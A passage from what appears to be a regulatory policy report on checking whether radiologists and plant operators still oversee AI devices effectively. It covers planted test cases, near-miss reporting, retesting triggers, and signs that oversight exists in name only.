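A hospital can monitor a team in use by adding stored scans with known device errors to the normal queue, and revealing each one as soon as the radiologist has finished. Because radiologists don't know which scans are tests, this shows how they behave on an ordinary day. Reading the test scans takes time away from patients, so the hospital can use only a few. If radiologists normally catch 60% of the device's misses, about 16 planted misses would usually be enough to reveal a fall to 30%, but a fall to 50% would take about 150. Planted scans can therefore give early warning of a sharp drop in vigilance, but are poor at detecting a slow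 decline.

How often to run these checks is uncertain, because few studies follow people for long enough. HSE's planned ThinkSHARP research on cognitive offloading may help, but HSE has not announced any results. The most useful study for a regulator would test the same operators several times over a year or more, with and without the assistant. If a chemical plant's operators became noticeably slower at ranking alarms unaided after six months, an annual check would be too late.

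Until such results exist, a regulator could begin with frequent checks and allow longer gaps for teams whose results stay stable. That would cost more in the first year, but the regulator would not have to guess at a permanent interval.

### Near misses and triggers for retesting

A near miss here is an AI error that someone caught before it harmed a patient. Reports of near misses show what kinds of error the device makes and how people notice them, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. If it falls from 20 a month to 5, the device may have improved, radiologists may have stopped noticing its errors, or they may have become too busy to report them. A second radiologist can help distinguish between these explanations by reading a random sample of scans without seeing the device's output or the first radiologist's report.

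Reporting systems may need to change to collect this information. In the Airlock report, MHRA recommended considering how to strengthen incident reporting for AI devices. HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on changes to the regulations for reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences in workplaces such as chemical plants, and on a digital reporting service. Regulators could add a simple question about whether an AI system gave advice before the event, and whether anyone followed or rejected it.

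IMDRF suggests setting thresholds in advance that will prompt an investigation. The table gives examples for the haemorrhage device, with invented figures.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| A new version of the device | Run it on stored scans, and test the radiologists again if the pattern of errors has changed |
| A quarter of the radiologists have changed since the last test | Test the new radiologists |
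| Time per scan falls below eight minutes | Repeat the test at the new pace |
| Unaided detection falls by five percentage points | Increase unaided practice and look for the cause |
| Radiologists miss 10 of 16 planted errors | Add a second reader while the hospital investigates |
| Three similar near misses in a month | Check past scans for the same error and tell the manufacturer |

A trigger should lead to an investigation, not automatically to a ban, because some alarms will be due to chance. Radiologists whose true rescue rate was still 60% would miss at least 10 of 16 planted errors about 6% of the time, so a hospital that ran this check monthly should expect a false alarm roughly every year and a half.

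Manufacturers are legally required to monitor their devices, but IMDRF acknowledges that they may depend on hospitals for much of the data. The purchase contract should therefore specify which records the hospital will share, including radiologists' decisions and the device's scores.

### Signs of oversight in name only

An inspector can't watch every radiologist, but records may show that people have stopped checking the AI. Warning signs include:

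- staff almost never override the AI
- they approve results faster than they could read the case
- they make fewer and smaller edits to AI-written text than they used to
- they stop sending feedback about errors
- they accept results at the same rate however confident the AI is.

None of these proves that oversight has failed. An inspector should expect an override rate near zero if the AI is almost always right, so the rate is informative only when compared with the AI's error rate. In the earlier invented example, the device was wrong on 110 of 1,100 scans, or 10%. If radiologists overrode it on only 1% of scans, they corrected at most 11 errors, and at least 99 went uncorrected. If the device had been wrong on only 1% of scans, radiologists could have corrected every error with the same override rate.

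A high override rate does not prove good oversight either, since radiologists may be rejecting correct findings. IMDRF suggests that a manufacturer may want to investigate when clinicians frequently override a device that seems to be working as expected. The clinicians may know something about their patients that the device does not take into account, or the display may be confusing them.

Short review times are also ambiguous. Some scans are obviously normal, and the software may record only the time spent on the final screen, even if the radiologist first studied the images on another monitor. Long times can make a review look more careful than it was, for example if someone opened a scan and then answered the phone. Participants in the Airlock workshop thought that falling review times could be a useful signal but needed careful interpretation, because many other things affect how clinicians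 work.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than any one alone. Suppose a radiologist approves 200 scans in a row, most of them in less time than it takes to scroll through the images, and the device is known to be wrong on one scan in ten. An innocent explanation would be hard to find. The inspector should still check by having someone else read a sample of those scans, or by looking at how the radiologist handled planted errors.

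The right response to over-reliance depends on its cause. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how they accept the AI's output. If managers use these records mainly to discipline individuals, staff may occasionally override the AI just to look attentive, which would make the records useless. Participants in the Airlock workshop attributed over-reliance more to the system, the clinical setting and work pressure than to any one person. If every radiologist on the night shift approves scans too quickly, the hospital should first look at how many scans it gives them.
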